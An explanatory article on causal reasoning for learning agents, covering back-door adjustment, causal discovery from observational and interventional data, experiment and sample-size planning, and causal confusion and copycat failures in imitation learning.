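A back-door path is one that starts with an arrow into the treatment. Adjustment works if the chosen variables block every back-door path and none of them is downstream of the treatment. The only back-door path here is drug ← hypertension ← resistance → survival. Adjusting for hypertension blocks it, so nobody has to measure resistance. Both treatments must also occur in each group, and they do here because doctors depart from their usual rule 10 per cent of the time.

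If the log omits hypertension, the survival rates of 74.1 per cent among treated patients and 32.0 per cent among untreated patients are equally compatible with a drug that really does more than double survival. Treated survivors make up 21.5 per cent of all patients, and how the untreated 71 per cent would have fared on the drug is unknown. Survival could therefore be anywhere from 21.5 to 92.5 per cent if everyone took the drug and, by the same reasoning, from 22.7 to 51.7 per cent if nobody did. The drug could raise survival by as much as 69.8 points or lower it by as much as 30.2, and a larger log would not narrow that range. Even with hypertension in the log, adjustment would fail if doctors also responded to some unrecorded sign of resistance, since this would open a second back-door path.

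We cannot decide from the data alone what to adjust for, because causal models in the same equivalence class can require different adjustments. In both the chain and the fork above, Y is 1 in 68 per cent of cases when X is 1 and 32 per cent when X is 0, and adjusting for Z removes the whole difference. That is correct for the fork, where X has no effect on Y, but wrong for the chain, where forcing X from 0 to 1 would raise the share of cases in which Y is 1 from 32 to 68 per cent.

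### Assumptions that orient arrows without experiments

Anyone who uses a known causal graph relies mainly on its missing arrows. Bareinboim and colleagues point out in their introduction to causal reinforcement learning that an arrow only allows for one variable to influence another, while a missing arrow rules that influence out. An engineer who draws a graph of a robot's surroundings should therefore spend most effort on justifying the arrows they leave out.

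Time order is often the easiest assumption to defend. If timestamps showed that the button always moved before the light, that would rule out the signal machine, but not the timer machine. When we know the order of all the variables, have recorded every common cause, and can assume faithfulness, observational data determine the whole graph. The direct causes of each variable are the earlier variables that still help to predict it once we know the other earlier ones. A log with one entry per minute may not preserve the order of events within each minute.

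The shape of the noise can also show which variable is the cause. Suppose that X is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and that Y is X plus a coin toss worth 0 or 1. The noise in Y has the same spread at every value of X. If we instead describe X as a function of Y plus noise, the spread of the noise depends on Y, because X is certain when Y is 0 or 3 but has two possible values when Y is 1 or 2. If we assume that noise adds to the effect and is independent of the cause, only X → Y fits the data.

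This fails when the relation is linear and everything is Gaussian (bell-shaped). If X and the noise both have variance 1 and Y is their sum, then X is also half of Y plus independent Gaussian noise, so both directions fit. These methods therefore need non-Gaussian noise or a non-linear relation. Richens and Everitt cite Hoyer and colleagues (2008) as an example of such an exception. The simplest versions also assume no hidden common cause. The button table has no asymmetry to exploit, because the button and the light disagree 20 per cent of the time whichever comes first.

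Data from several environments can help reveal the causal model if the environments differ in the right way. Suppose that the button is down half of the time at one site and 80 per cent of the time at another. In the wired machine, the light is on in 80 per cent of the button-down records at both sites, but the share of light-on records with the button down rises from 80 to 94 per cent. The stable relation runs from cause to effect, so the comparison rules out a signal machine in which only the frequency of the light differs between the sites. It does not rule out the timer machine, because a timer that runs 80 per cent of the time at the second site would produce the same records.

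Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, turn this kind of comparison into a method for choosing between three possible structures that link features to a label, such as a patient's measurements to a diagnosis. Each structure implies a different independence:

- If the label causes the features, the useful features are independent of the environment once we know the label.
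- If features cause the label and a hidden confounder acts on the features, the label is independent of the environment once we know the useful features.
- If the hidden confounder instead affects the label and some of its effects, the useful features are independent of the environment.

The method learns features that predict the label while penalising violations of each condition. Only the condition that belongs to the true structure can hold without a loss of predictive information. Behnam and Wang proved that the method finds the true structure as data accumulate if the environments vary enough. It also found the true structure on benchmarks where that structure was known. The proof covers only these three candidates and requires that the environment act through hidden causes and not alter the causal relation between features and label.

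### What the training data must contain for transfer

In transfer learning, an agent trains on data from some source domains and must then perform well in a different target domain. A transfer algorithm computes its policies from the training data alone, so by Richens and Everitt's theorem it can be robust to every mixture of local interventions only if causal discovery is possible, meaning that those data determine an approximate causal model.

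Their example is a program that predicts a label Y from a feature X, where the label causes the feature. Suppose the label is a disease and the feature is a symptom, with the same frequencies as in the button table. Unlimited labelled data from the source domain would establish P(X, Y), but not whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Unlabelled samples from a shifted domain can in principle reveal this. If an outbreak raises the share of people with the disease from 50 to 90 per cent, the share with the symptom rises from 50 to 74 per cent (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). If the symptom caused the disease instead, a change in the process that produces the disease from the symptom would leave the share with the symptom at 50 per cent.

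This inference depends on knowing that the shift acted on the label, because a change in X itself could also raise its frequency to 74 per cent. After the outbreak, 69 per cent of people without the symptom have the disease, so the program should predict disease for everyone. But if X caused Y and only the frequency of X had changed, the old rule of predicting disease in people with the symptom would still be best.

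### What experiments leave open

Interventional data can also fail to determine the causal model. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* assumes that forcing one variable shifts the distribution of another by more than some threshold if and only if a directed path leads from the first to the second. This assumption can hold even with hidden confounders. Under it, forcing each variable in turn shows which variables are upstream of which. But the pattern of shifts is the same for the chain X → Z → Y whether or not there is also a direct arrow from X to Y. Changing X while holding Z fixed would show whether that arrow exists.

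Experiments may also fail to determine what happens when nobody intervenes. Bareinboim and colleagues show this with a made-up example in which a store manager sees whether the stock is full and decides whether to order more. On 90 per cent of days, an unrecorded operating error reverses both the manager's decision and which decision earns a profit. The manager therefore always makes the losing choice, and earns the reward of 1 only on the 10 per cent of days when a price fluctuation reverses the result.

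An agent that takes over ordering is not subject to the error in its own decisions. It earns 0.82 a day on average if it orders exactly when the stock is full. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, the manager's policy is worth 1 in total and the agent's is worth 8.2. Two other stores show why neither kind of data is enough to predict the other:

| | Manager's average reward | Agent orders only when full | Agent orders only when empty |
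|---|---|---|---|
| Actual store | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Store where orders do not affect profit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Store where the error affects only the manager's decision | 0.244 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

In the manager's log, the average reward is 0.1 for every combination of stock and order, both in the actual store and in the one where orders do not matter. An agent that learned from the log would have no reason to prefer either policy. The agent's own trials give the same rewards in the actual store and in the last store, so the agent cannot tell from them whether the manager earns 0.1 or 0.244.

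The store is a Markov decision process with unobserved noise, which means that the current stock and order contain everything in the recorded past that helps predict what comes next. This holds in both the log and the agent's trials, so testing for it would not reveal the confounding. A trial that included some days under the manager's usual control would supply both kinds of data.

### Variables that must be learned from pixels

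All of this assumes that somebody has already chosen the variables. A learner that receives only pixels from a camera must infer both the hidden variables, such as the positions of objects, and the causal arrows between them. Different sets of hidden variables can produce identical images.

For example, two sensors might read A + B and A − B, where A and B are independent Gaussian variables with variance 1. The readings are uncorrelated, so they also fit a model in which each sensor measures a separate variable. Fixing A at zero makes the readings B and −B, which are exact opposites. In the second model, fixing one variable would hold one reading constant while the other varied as before, so the experiment rules that model out.

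Squires and colleagues proved in 2023 that when both the causal model and the mapping to observations are linear, one intervention on each hidden variable is enough to identify the model, and leaving out even one variable can make it unidentifiable. For general non-linear models and mappings, von Kügelgen and colleagues proved in the same year that two different hard interventions on each hidden variable are enough, even if the learner doesn't know which variable each one targeted. In both cases, the order and units of the recovered variables remain arbitrary. Behnam and Wang's method also works on images, but it selects a structure and a set of useful features rather than recovering each hidden variable.

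### A checklist

| Data and assumptions | Can settle | Cannot settle |
|---|---|---|
| Observational data alone | Predictions while conditions stay the same | The effect of any action |
| Observational data, every common cause recorded, faithfulness | The graph up to its equivalence class | Chain or fork |
| Observational data and a known graph, with all back-door paths blocked | The effect of the treatment | Whether the graph is right |
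| Observational data with time order | Which arrows cannot run backwards | Whether a hidden cause drives both variables |
| Observational data with additive noise, non-Gaussian or non-linear, and no hidden common cause | The direction of an arrow | Whether those assumptions hold |
| Several environments that differ in a known process | The direction of some arrows | Hidden causes that mimic a direct effect |
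| Labelled source data and unlabelled data after a known shift in the label | Whether the label affects the features | What changed, if nobody knows where the shift acted |
| Records of randomised actions | The effects of those actions | How other parts of the environment affect one another, or how the usual decision-maker performs |
| Interventions on each variable in turn | Which variables are upstream of which | Direct or indirect influence, from the shifts alone |
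| Pixels, with enough hard interventions on every hidden variable | The hidden variables and their graph | The variables' original order and units |

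## Planning how many experiments and samples to collect

When part of a causal model can only be learned from experiments, the designer must decide how many different experiments to run and how many samples to collect in each. The number of experiments needed depends mainly on how many variables the designer can set at once, and the number of samples depends mainly on how weak the effects are.

### How many different experiments to run

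Suppose each experiment randomises one or more variables and leaves the rest alone. Randomising a variable cuts it off from its usual causes, so the results show what it affects but not what affects it. Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012), in *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, calculated how many such experiments it takes to find the whole causal graph of N variables. They assumed faithfulness, no hidden common causes or feedback loops, and enough samples in each experiment to show exactly which variables are independent.

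For any two variables A and B, an experiment that randomises A but not B shows whether A directly causes B. If A does not, B might still directly cause A, or neither might directly cause the other. The designer can tell which is true by randomising B but not A, or by randomising neither and checking whether A and B stay dependent whichever other variables the designer conditions on. An experiment that randomises both gives no information about whether either directly causes the other.

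If each experiment can set only one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough to identify the causal graph of N variables, for N ≥ 3. Suppose that B causes A, and that both cause C. Randomising A shows that A affects C. It also makes A and B independent overall but dependent given C, so C must be a collider, which means B affects it too. But randomising A also removes any effect of B on A, so this experiment can't show whether B normally causes A. Randomising B shows that it does, so two experiments identify the whole graph. In the worst case, at least N − 1 experiments are needed, even if each is chosen after seeing the earlier results.

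Randomising many variables in the same experiment reduces the number of experiments needed for N variables to about log₂ N + 1. For example, a designer with eight variables can label them in binary from 000 to 111. The first experiment randomises every variable whose first digit is 1, and the next two do the same for the second and third digits. Any two labels differ in at least one digit, so at least one experiment randomises one variable of the pair without the other. All three experiments randomise variable 111, so finding out which variables cause it takes a further run with no intervention. With seven variables, the designer can leave out the label 111 and skip that run.

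| Variables | Experiments, setting one variable at a time | Experiments, setting any number at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 64 | 63 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 10 |

The plans in the right-hand column randomise about half of the variables in each experiment, which is often impractical. If the designer can set at most k of N variables at once, Eberhardt and colleagues give the number of experiments as (N/k − 1) + (N/2k) log₂ k, which is 19 for 64 variables and k = 8. A later construction needs only 16, although they had argued that no plan could beat their formula in the worst case. It arranges the 64 variables in an 8 × 8 grid and randomises one row or one column at a time. Any two variables are in different rows or different columns, so each is randomised without the other in at least one experiment.

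*Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* (2025) uses the general version, which Shanmugam and colleagues published in 2015. With at most M variables per experiment, it needs no more than ⌈N/M⌉ × ⌈log N⌉ experiments, where the logarithm has base ⌈N/M⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.

### When observational data save experiments

The worst case is a graph in which every variable is directly connected to every other, because observational data then reveal none of the directions. In most systems they reveal some. Once they have narrowed the possible graphs to an equivalence class, experiments only have to determine the direction of the arrows that could still point either way.

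Elahi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Online Experimental Design for Causal Discovery*, plan these experiments with a graph separating system, which is a list of sets of variables. For every connection whose direction is unknown, at least one set contains exactly one of the two variables it links. With unlimited samples, randomising each set in turn would determine every direction.

For example, suppose that observational data on four variables show a direct connection between every pair except A and C, but don't determine any of the directions. The sets {B} and {D} form a separating system. Randomising B determines the directions of its connections with A, C and D, and randomising D does the same for its connections with A and C. A and C don't need to be separated, because no arrow connects them. Two single-variable experiments are therefore enough, whereas the designer would need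 three without the observational data. In a larger graph, the designer can colour the variables so that no two connected ones share a colour, and then separate the colours instead of the individual variables.

The saving can be much larger in a sparse graph. Suppose observational data show 100 variables connected in a line with no colliders. All the arrows must then point away from a single source variable, so there are 100 possible graphs. If the designer randomises a variable near the middle, the neighbour on the source's side does not respond, which rules out about half of the line. Repeating this on the remaining variables finds the source in at most six experiments. A list of single-variable experiments fixed in advance would need 50, because it has to include at least one end of every connection.

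Zhou, Elahi and Kocaoglu (2024), in *Sample Efficient Bayesian Learning of Causal Graphs from Interventions*, note that adaptive plans usually need fewer experiments, whereas fixed plans let the designer run them all in parallel. They also cite a limit on how much an adaptive plan can save. If a graph contains ten variables that are all connected to one another, and observational data don't determine the directions of those connections, even an adaptive plan needs at least five single-variable experiments.

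An experimenter who needs only one effect may not have to find the whole graph. Zhou and colleagues adapted their method to estimate the probability that a given set of variables is suitable for back-door adjustment. In simulations, they used the adapted method to estimate the effects of variables that the experimenter could not set, by experimenting on other variables.

### Accepting some wrong arrows in a large graph

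In a system with hundreds or thousands of variables, a designer might accept a few mistakes to run fewer experiments. *Theoretical Guarantees for Causal Discovery on Large Random Graphs* calculates how many mistakes to expect if each variable is equally likely to be randomised in a single-variable experiment. The method ranks all the variables, placing each randomised variable, as far as possible, before those that respond to it and after those that do not. An arrow from cause to effect counts as a mistake if the ranking places the effect first.

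Experiments on other variables can also help to orient an arrow. Suppose A and K both cause B, but K has no effect on A. Randomising K changes B but not A, so the ranking places K after A and before B. This correctly puts A before B, even though neither was randomised.

Dense graphs offer many such opportunities, because most variables have many causes. If each pair of variables has a 20 per cent chance of being connected, and the designer randomises about half the variables, the paper's bound on the average share of wrong arrows is about 6 per cent for 100 variables and 0.5 per cent for 1,000. In sparse graphs, the bound does not shrink to zero as the graph grows. For a very large graph with an average of two connections per variable, it is about 18 per cent if the designer randomises half the variables and 4 per cent if they randomise three-quarters.

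In simulations with 30 to 2,000 variables, results for individual graphs also generally varied less as the graphs got larger, though the spread remained less stable in graphs with a few very highly connected variables. These calculations assume that the designer knows the distribution in each experiment exactly, and that every downstream variable responds by more than a set threshold.

The paper also cites Hu and colleagues (2014) and Katz and colleagues (2019), who showed that the expected number of experiments needed to find every arrow in a random graph stays constant as the number of variables grows. This is far below the worst-case number. However, most work of this kind assumes that the designer already knows the equivalence class and has recorded every common cause.

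### How many samples to collect in each experiment

When someone presses the button, the light is on with probability 0.8 in the wired machine and 0.5 in the other two. To decide whether the button works, we could press it n times and conclude that it does if the light is on more than 65 per cent of the time, halfway between the two predictions.

Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a mistake. It states that the observed share in n independent trials will be too high by at least t with probability no greater than exp(−2nt²), and the same limit applies to its being too low by at least t. Here t is 0.15, so we need

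exp(−2n × 0.15²) ≤ 0.05

which gives n ≥ ln(20) / 0.045 = 66.6, or 67 forced presses. No number of passive records would do instead, because all three machines produce the same records.

Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it holds for any probabilities. An exact calculation for 0.8 and 0.5 shows that 30 presses would be enough for the same 5 per cent error. But the inequality makes it easy to see how the cost depends on the size of the effect:

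| Chance of light when pressed, if the button works | Chance if it does not | Presses for 5 per cent error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 67 |
| 0.65 | 0.50 | 267 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 2,397 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of presses, since t appears squared in the formula.

Adding comparisons increases the number of trials needed per comparison much less than detecting weaker effects does, because that number grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Eight variables form 28 pairs. If each pair required the same choice between 0.8 and 0.5, we could keep the total chance of any mistake below 5 per cent by allowing each comparison an error probability of 0.05/28. Each comparison would then need ln(28/0.05) / 0.045, or 141 trials, about twice as many as for one pair.

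### Blocking parts of a chain reaction

Panayiotou and Şimşek (2026), in *Causal Discovery in Action*, derive a similar formula for chain-reaction systems, such as a ball that knocks over a domino, which presses a button. Each object has at most one direct trigger but may trigger several others. An object can fail by chance even when its trigger works. In each trial, the experimenter holds one object still and records which others move.

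Blocking an object always stops everything downstream of it. The method therefore concludes that B is downstream of A if B never moves in any trial where A is blocked. It can only go wrong if B is not downstream of A but happens to fail in all of those trials. Let q be the smallest probability that an object moves when the experimenter blocks something that is not upstream of it. With n trials per blocked object, the chance of this mistake for one pair is at most (1 − q)ⁿ, which is no greater than exp(−qn). There are N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so the chance of any mistake is at most

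N(N − 1) exp(−qn)

For N = 10 and q = 0.2, an error of at most 5 per cent requires n ≥ ln(90/0.05) / 0.2 = 37.5, so 38 trials per variable, or 380 in total. With 100 variables, the requirement rises to 61 trials per variable, but the total rises to 6,100 because there are more variables to block. Once we know which objects are downstream of which, the direct trigger of each object is the closest one upstream.

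The bound can be much higher than necessary. Panayiotou and Şimşek tested the method on six simulated machines with 4 to 24 objects. With the largest random displacements they tried, one or two blocks per object were enough to recover the whole graph at least 95 per cent of the time. The smallest machine needed two blocks per object, whereas the formula gives 13 for its estimated q of 0.424.

They also tested two rules that used only passive observation, one based on collisions and the other on the order of events. Both rules made many more mistakes, even though they had perfect information about when objects moved and collided. For instance, if two buttons go down at the same moment and release two different objects, the timing does not show which button released which object.

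Passive data would eventually be enough in this model if every object sometimes failed by chance, because each failure has the same downstream effect as a block. But if an object never fails, even unlimited passive data may leave its effects unknown. A designer with plenty of old logs could therefore look for natural failures first, then deliberately block only the objects that never fail.

### Sample sizes for Gaussian graphs

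A linear Gaussian model describes continuous variables, such as temperatures or voltages. Each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus bell-shaped noise. Observational data alone usually don't determine the direction of every arrow. In the earlier example, where X had variance 1 and Y was X plus noise of variance 1, either direction fitted the data. But an arrow from Y to X would need noise of variance 2 in Y and 0.5 in X. If we assume that the noise in every variable has the same variance, the arrow must go from X to Y.

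*Learning Gaussian DAG Models Without Condition Number Bounds* (Daskalakis, Kandiros and Yao, 2025) uses this equal-variance assumption to recover the whole graph from observational data. If the noise has variance 1 and the weakest arrow has a weight of size b, a variable with no causes has variance 1, while any variable with a cause has variance at least 1 + b². The algorithm starts a list with the variables whose variance is close to 1. It then repeatedly adds a variable whose remaining variance is close to 1 after accounting for some of those already listed, which puts the variables in causal order. Finally, it uses regressions to find which earlier variables directly cause each later one.

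Let d be the largest number of direct causes that any variable has, and δ the permitted chance of error. They proved that the numbers of samples sufficient for the two stages are

- C (1/b⁴) (d log(N/d) + log(1/δ)) to find the order
- C (τ/b²) (d log(N/d) + log(1/δ)) to find the direct causes, once the order is correct

Here C is a constant, and τ is 1 plus the largest sum of squared weights on the arrows leaving any one variable. They also proved that, in the worst case, any method needs a number of samples proportional to log N times the larger of 1/b⁴ and τ/b². The upper and lower limits therefore differ only by a factor of about d.

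The fourth power arises because the algorithm must distinguish a variance of 1 from a variance of 1 + b². The standard error of an estimated variance near 1 is about √(2/n), so keeping it below a fixed fraction of b² requires n to grow as 1/b⁴. For the gap to be four standard errors wide, the algorithm needs 512 samples if the weakest arrow has strength b = 0.5, and 16 times as many (8,192) if b = 0.25.

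Adding variables has a far smaller effect. If no variable has more than four direct causes and δ is 0.05, going from 100 variables to 10,000 slightly more than doubles the first bound.

An experiment can detect a weak arrow with much less data than passive observation. If we set X to 2 in half of the trials and −2 in the other half, the average of Y differs between the two halves by 4b, with a standard error of 2/√n. For b = 0.25, a difference of four standard errors requires only 64 trials, compared with 8,192 passive samples. For b = 0.5 it requires 16 trials, so halving b multiplies the number of trials needed by 4, compared with 16 for passive samples. This advantage depends on being able to set X well outside its usual range.

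Earlier bounds for Gaussian graphs also grew with the condition number of the data, which is large when some combination of the variables varies much less than others. In a chain of 20 variables where each is twice the previous one plus noise, the condition number is over 500,000, but τ is only 5. In simulations with 10 to 25 variables, the new algorithm was less accurate than an older one up to about 400 samples, and more accurate beyond that.

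Daskalakis and colleagues' theorem does not give a value for C, so it shows how the number of samples needed grows but not exactly how many to collect. A designer would need a pilot study or a simulation to estimate that number. Computing time is also a constraint because it grows as N to the power 2d + 2. With four direct causes per variable, doubling the number of variables multiplies the computing time by about 1,000. Daskalakis and colleagues also provide a faster algorithm, but it has a higher bound on the number of samples and requires a limit on the variance of every variable.

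The equal-variance assumption is also easy to violate. Recording Y in units twice as large would halve its values and reduce its variance from 2 to 0.5. The algorithm would then place Y before X, and more data would make this mistake more likely.

### Choosing the next experiment and deciding when to stop

A designer can also decide both quantities during the study. Suppose we start with even odds between the wired machine and the signal machine, and press the button. Each time the light is on, we multiply the odds in favour of the wired machine by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each time it is off, by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. We could stop when the odds reach 19 to 1 in either direction, which corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. Seven presses would be enough if the light came on every time, but we would need 16 if it stayed off three times along the way.

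If we could also force the light on or off, we would have to choose between doing that and pressing the button. An experiment's usefulness for telling two models apart is usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average amount by which one result raises the log odds of the true model. If the wired machine is real, this is 0.193 for each press of the button and 0.223 for each time we force the light, so forcing the light is better. If the signal machine is real, the figures are swapped, so pressing the button is better. The best experiment therefore depends on which model is true, and an adaptive method has to rely on its current best guess.

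Elahi and colleagues' track-and-stop algorithm does this for larger graphs. It begins with the equivalence class, the observational distribution and a separating system. For each set of variables in the system, it lists the possible directions of the connections that the experiment would test, and calculates what results each possibility predicts. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Run each experiment once.
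2. Find the candidate graph that makes the results so far most probable.
3. Find the rival graph that is hardest to rule out, given the current mix of experiments.
4. Give more weight to the experiments whose results differ most from that rival's predictions.
5. Run the experiment that has fallen furthest behind its accumulated weight. If some experiment has run fewer than √t times after t samples, run that one instead.
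6. Stop if the evidence against every rival is strong enough to keep the chance of a wrong answer below δ. Otherwise, return to step 2.

The minimum of √t runs in step 5 prevents misleading early results from making the algorithm neglect a useful experiment. The number of candidate graphs can double with each undirected connection, so Elahi and colleagues also provide a practical version that deals with each set of variables separately. They recommend reducing δ and collecting more data if the separate answers contradict one another.

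They compared this version with four other methods on random graphs, including complete graphs of five to seven variables, and on a model of protein signalling in human cells. It made fewer mistakes than the others for the same number of interventional samples. However, the algorithm assumes the observational distribution is already known. When they started it from a wrong equivalence class, as a designer with too little observational data might, the number of mistakes stopped falling before it reached zero.

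*FOCUS* (Xu and Zhang, 2026) introduces a method of the same name for linear Gaussian models that needs no existing data. At each step, the method either observes the system passively or sets one variable to the highest or lowest value in its permitted range. Xu and Zhang proved that intermediate values offer no advantage, so with six variables there are only 13 actions to choose from.

After each sample, FOCUS estimates the graph, the weights of the arrows and the variance of the noise. It then looks for the closest alternative among models that have a different graph or at least one weight that differs by ε or more. Like track-and-stop, it shifts its sampling towards the actions that best distinguish the current estimate from that alternative, while continuing to sample every action.

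Checking the results after every sample creates many chances to stop too early. FOCUS divides the permitted error probability, δ, among the checks, allowing 6δ/(π²t²) at check t. These add up to no more than δ, however long the study continues. With probability at least 1 − δ, the graph is correct and every weight is within ε of its true value when FOCUS stops.

Xu and Zhang also proved a lower limit on the average number of samples for any method with this guarantee:

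(1 − 2δ) ln((1 − δ)/δ) / I

where I is the information per sample against the hardest rival, under the best possible mix of actions. The same reasoning applies to the button. For δ = 0.05 and I = 0.193, it gives an average of at least 14 presses if the wired machine is real. Reducing δ to 0.005 roughly doubles this. The average for FOCUS also grows in proportion to log(1/δ), although it may be a constant factor above the minimum.

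In tests on 1,000 random graphs in each of five settings, with five to seven variables, FOCUS improved slightly more slowly than the other methods at first, then overtook them. One of these methods used the same estimator but chose its actions at random, so the comparison shows that choosing them adaptively helped. The estimated graph was often correct well before the weights were accurate. An agent that needs to know how much its actions will change something should therefore keep collecting data after the graph is correct.

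Both methods run until they reach a chosen confidence, so they are difficult to use with a fixed budget. Zhou and colleagues' method can stop after any number of samples. It assigns a probability to each possible set of directions for the connections that an experiment tests, updates these probabilities after each result, and returns the most probable directions when the budget runs out. In simulations, it needed fewer interventional samples than the other methods to reach the same accuracy. It still assumes unlimited observational data and no hidden common causes.

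### Weak effects, missing variables and uncertain targets

All of these sample sizes depend on an assumption about the weakest effect that matters. Pressing a button 67 times can rule out that it raises the chance of light from 0.5 to 0.8, but not that it raises the chance to 0.55. FOCUS and the main algorithm for Gaussian graphs both require a known lower limit on the weight of any arrow. If a real arrow is weaker than that limit, the stated confidence no longer applies and the algorithm may leave the arrow out. The designer should choose the limit based on which effects would change the agent's decisions, and treat weaker effects as unknown rather than absent.

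Missing variables can make a plan fail even with unlimited samples. Suppose the passive records of the timer machine show that the button and the light are correlated, but pressing the button many times doesn't affect the light. If we assume there are no hidden causes, we will wrongly conclude that the light affects the button. Forcing the light as well would show that the button doesn't respond to it either, so something else must drive both.

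To guard against this, the plan should randomise each variable in every pair at least once without the other. The construction in *Design of Experiment for Discovering Directed Mixed Graph* meets this requirement. For eight variables, with up to four randomised at a time, it needs at most six experiments. The plan should also keep the passive records, because they contain the correlation that the hidden cause has to explain.

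The calculations also assume that each experiment changes only the variables the designer meant to change. Suppose that whoever presses the button in the timer machine also knocks the timer into its "on" state. The light would then be on 80 per cent of the time, as in the wired machine. We would mistake one machine for the other, and increasing the number of presses from 67 to 67,000 would only make us more confident in that mistake.

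An intervention can also fail without anybody noticing. If half of the attempted presses in the wired machine have no effect on the button, the light is on in 65 per cent of the trials instead of 80. That is exactly our cut-off, so we would reach the right verdict only about half the time. If we knew the failure rate, we could move the cut-off, but we would need 267 attempts instead of 67. Zhou and colleagues point out that changing each gene accurately is still difficult, even though large amounts of passive data on gene activity are now easy to collect.

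Measurement errors can make additional trials harmful. The chain-reaction method decides that B is not downstream of A if it records even one movement of B while A is blocked. If the sensor falsely reports a movement in 1 per cent of trials, each pair that really is connected has a 32 per cent chance of at least one false report in 38 trials, and that chance rises with more trials. Panayiotou and Şimşek suggest allowing a small share of recorded movements. To set that share, the designer has to measure the sensor's error rate before planning the number of trials.

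## Training on recorded behaviour and the errors it causes

Experiments are slow and sometimes dangerous, so most agents begin by learning from logs of what experts or earlier policies did. The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the recorded action from the recorded observation. The policy can predict the recorded actions almost perfectly and still act badly. The log may contain features that accompanied the expert's actions without causing them, such as a brake light on the dashboard. It may also omit something the expert responded to, such as the sound of a horn.

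### Causal confusion

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduced the idea of causal confusion. Its example is a driving program that sees both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The program can predict most of the recorded braking from the light alone, without learning to look for pedestrians. On the road, it never starts braking, because it brakes only when the light is on and the light is off until it brakes. An identical program that cannot see the dashboard has to learn to brake for pedestrians, and drives well.

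They tested this on five simulated tasks: getting a weak car up a hill (MountainCar), making a one-legged robot hop (Hopper), and three Atari games. Some clones saw the expert's previous action, either as an extra number in the input or as a symbol on the screen. The others saw random noise in place of the number, or the screen without the symbol. Both kinds predicted held-out expert actions with almost no error. But when they performed the tasks themselves, the clones that saw the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to earn the same reward as the others or never earned it. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better than the others but played worse.

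A driving study by Wang and colleagues (2019), which de Haan and colleagues cite, found the same pattern without adding anything artificial. A clone that saw the car's recent path predicted held-out data better than one that did not, but it needed 2.9 interventions on average and had 6.5 collisions, compared with 1.3 and 3.4 for the other clone.

Statistical tests on the log would not have identified the misleading input. Such tests assume faithfulness, which MountainCar violates because the previous state and action completely determine the current state. Once de Haan and colleagues conditioned on the previous state and action, none of the three inputs carried more than 0.03 bits of information about the expert's next action, and the misleading input carried the most.

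Their method treats every input feature as either a cause of the expert's action or a nuisance. With n features there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is 8 for MountainCar but about a billion for Pong, where they compressed the screen into 30 features. They trained one network to handle every combination by hiding a random selection of features at each step. They then ran experiments to find which features to hide. In one version, the learner plays whole episodes with different features hidden, and a regression estimates how much each feature adds to the total reward. In the other, the learner finds situations where hiding different features leads to different actions, and asks the expert what to do.

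Playing tens of episodes was enough to find the true causes in MountainCar and Hopper and recover most of the lost reward. Asking the expert recovered part of that reward in those two tasks but did not work for the Atari games.

DAgger, which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, is the usual way to learn from an expert's answers. The learner acts, the expert says what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the learner retrains on the enlarged dataset. DAgger needed hundreds of answers in MountainCar, and tens of thousands in Hopper, to do about as well as a clone that had never seen the previous action. Asking targeted questions earned more reward than DAgger and required far fewer answers.

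The repair depends on features that separate causes from nuisance variables. When de Haan and colleagues mixed the three MountainCar inputs together, the reward after 20 expert answers fell from −140 to −165. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) applies the same random hiding and search to the image features of a more recent robot policy.

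### Inertia and copycat policies

The previous action is a common source of causal confusion because experts usually keep doing what they were just doing. Suppose a log contains 100 decisions by a driver who waits at a red light and then moves off. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action gets 99 of them right. When that policy controls the car, it repeats its own previous action instead, so the waiting car never moves.

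*Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) calls a version of this the inertia problem. In the training data, a stationary car almost always stayed stationary, so models trained to imitate it learned to associate low speed with not accelerating. They stopped too often and had trouble starting again. More driving data could make performance worse in unfamiliar surroundings, because most of it repeated the same few behaviours. As a partial remedy, Codevilla and colleagues also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the camera image, which made it rely less on the speedometer.

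*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) named the copycat problem and proposed that it arises when both the expert's actions are strongly correlated over time and the learner can work out past actions from its inputs. Two consecutive camera frames may be enough to reveal past actions, so leaving those actions out of the data does not prevent copying.

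One study trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine, for both clones and experts, on six simulated robots. On all six, the network predicted the clone's actions more accurately than the expert's. For Hopper, its error on the clone was about an eighth of its error on the expert. Clones that were more predictable relative to their experts tended to earn less reward. Some clones trained to control a running robot never started to move.

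Robots can also learn to rely on features other than their past actions. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested robot policies that take camera images and written instructions as input. In one training task, packing a fast-food order, every episode began with two burgers on the table, and the operator always packed one of them first. When the researchers varied the task, the policies failed to keep track of which steps they had completed.

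### When copying is the exact solution

In these examples, a large and varied enough log would contain cases that penalise copying. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which no amount of data would penalise it. A large robot model stays fixed, and a small network called a residual head learns to correct it from the moments when a human operator takes over. The training target is the operator's action minus the large model's action.

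Suppose the operator moves the gripper 5 mm to the right. If the large model proposed 2 mm, the head's target is 3 mm, and if it proposed 6 mm, the target is −1 mm. A head that receives the proposal as an input can fit both cases by learning "5 minus the proposal". Adding this to the proposal always gives 5, so the large model's contribution cancels out. The head then has to learn the operator's whole action from the camera images, with only a few corrections as training data.

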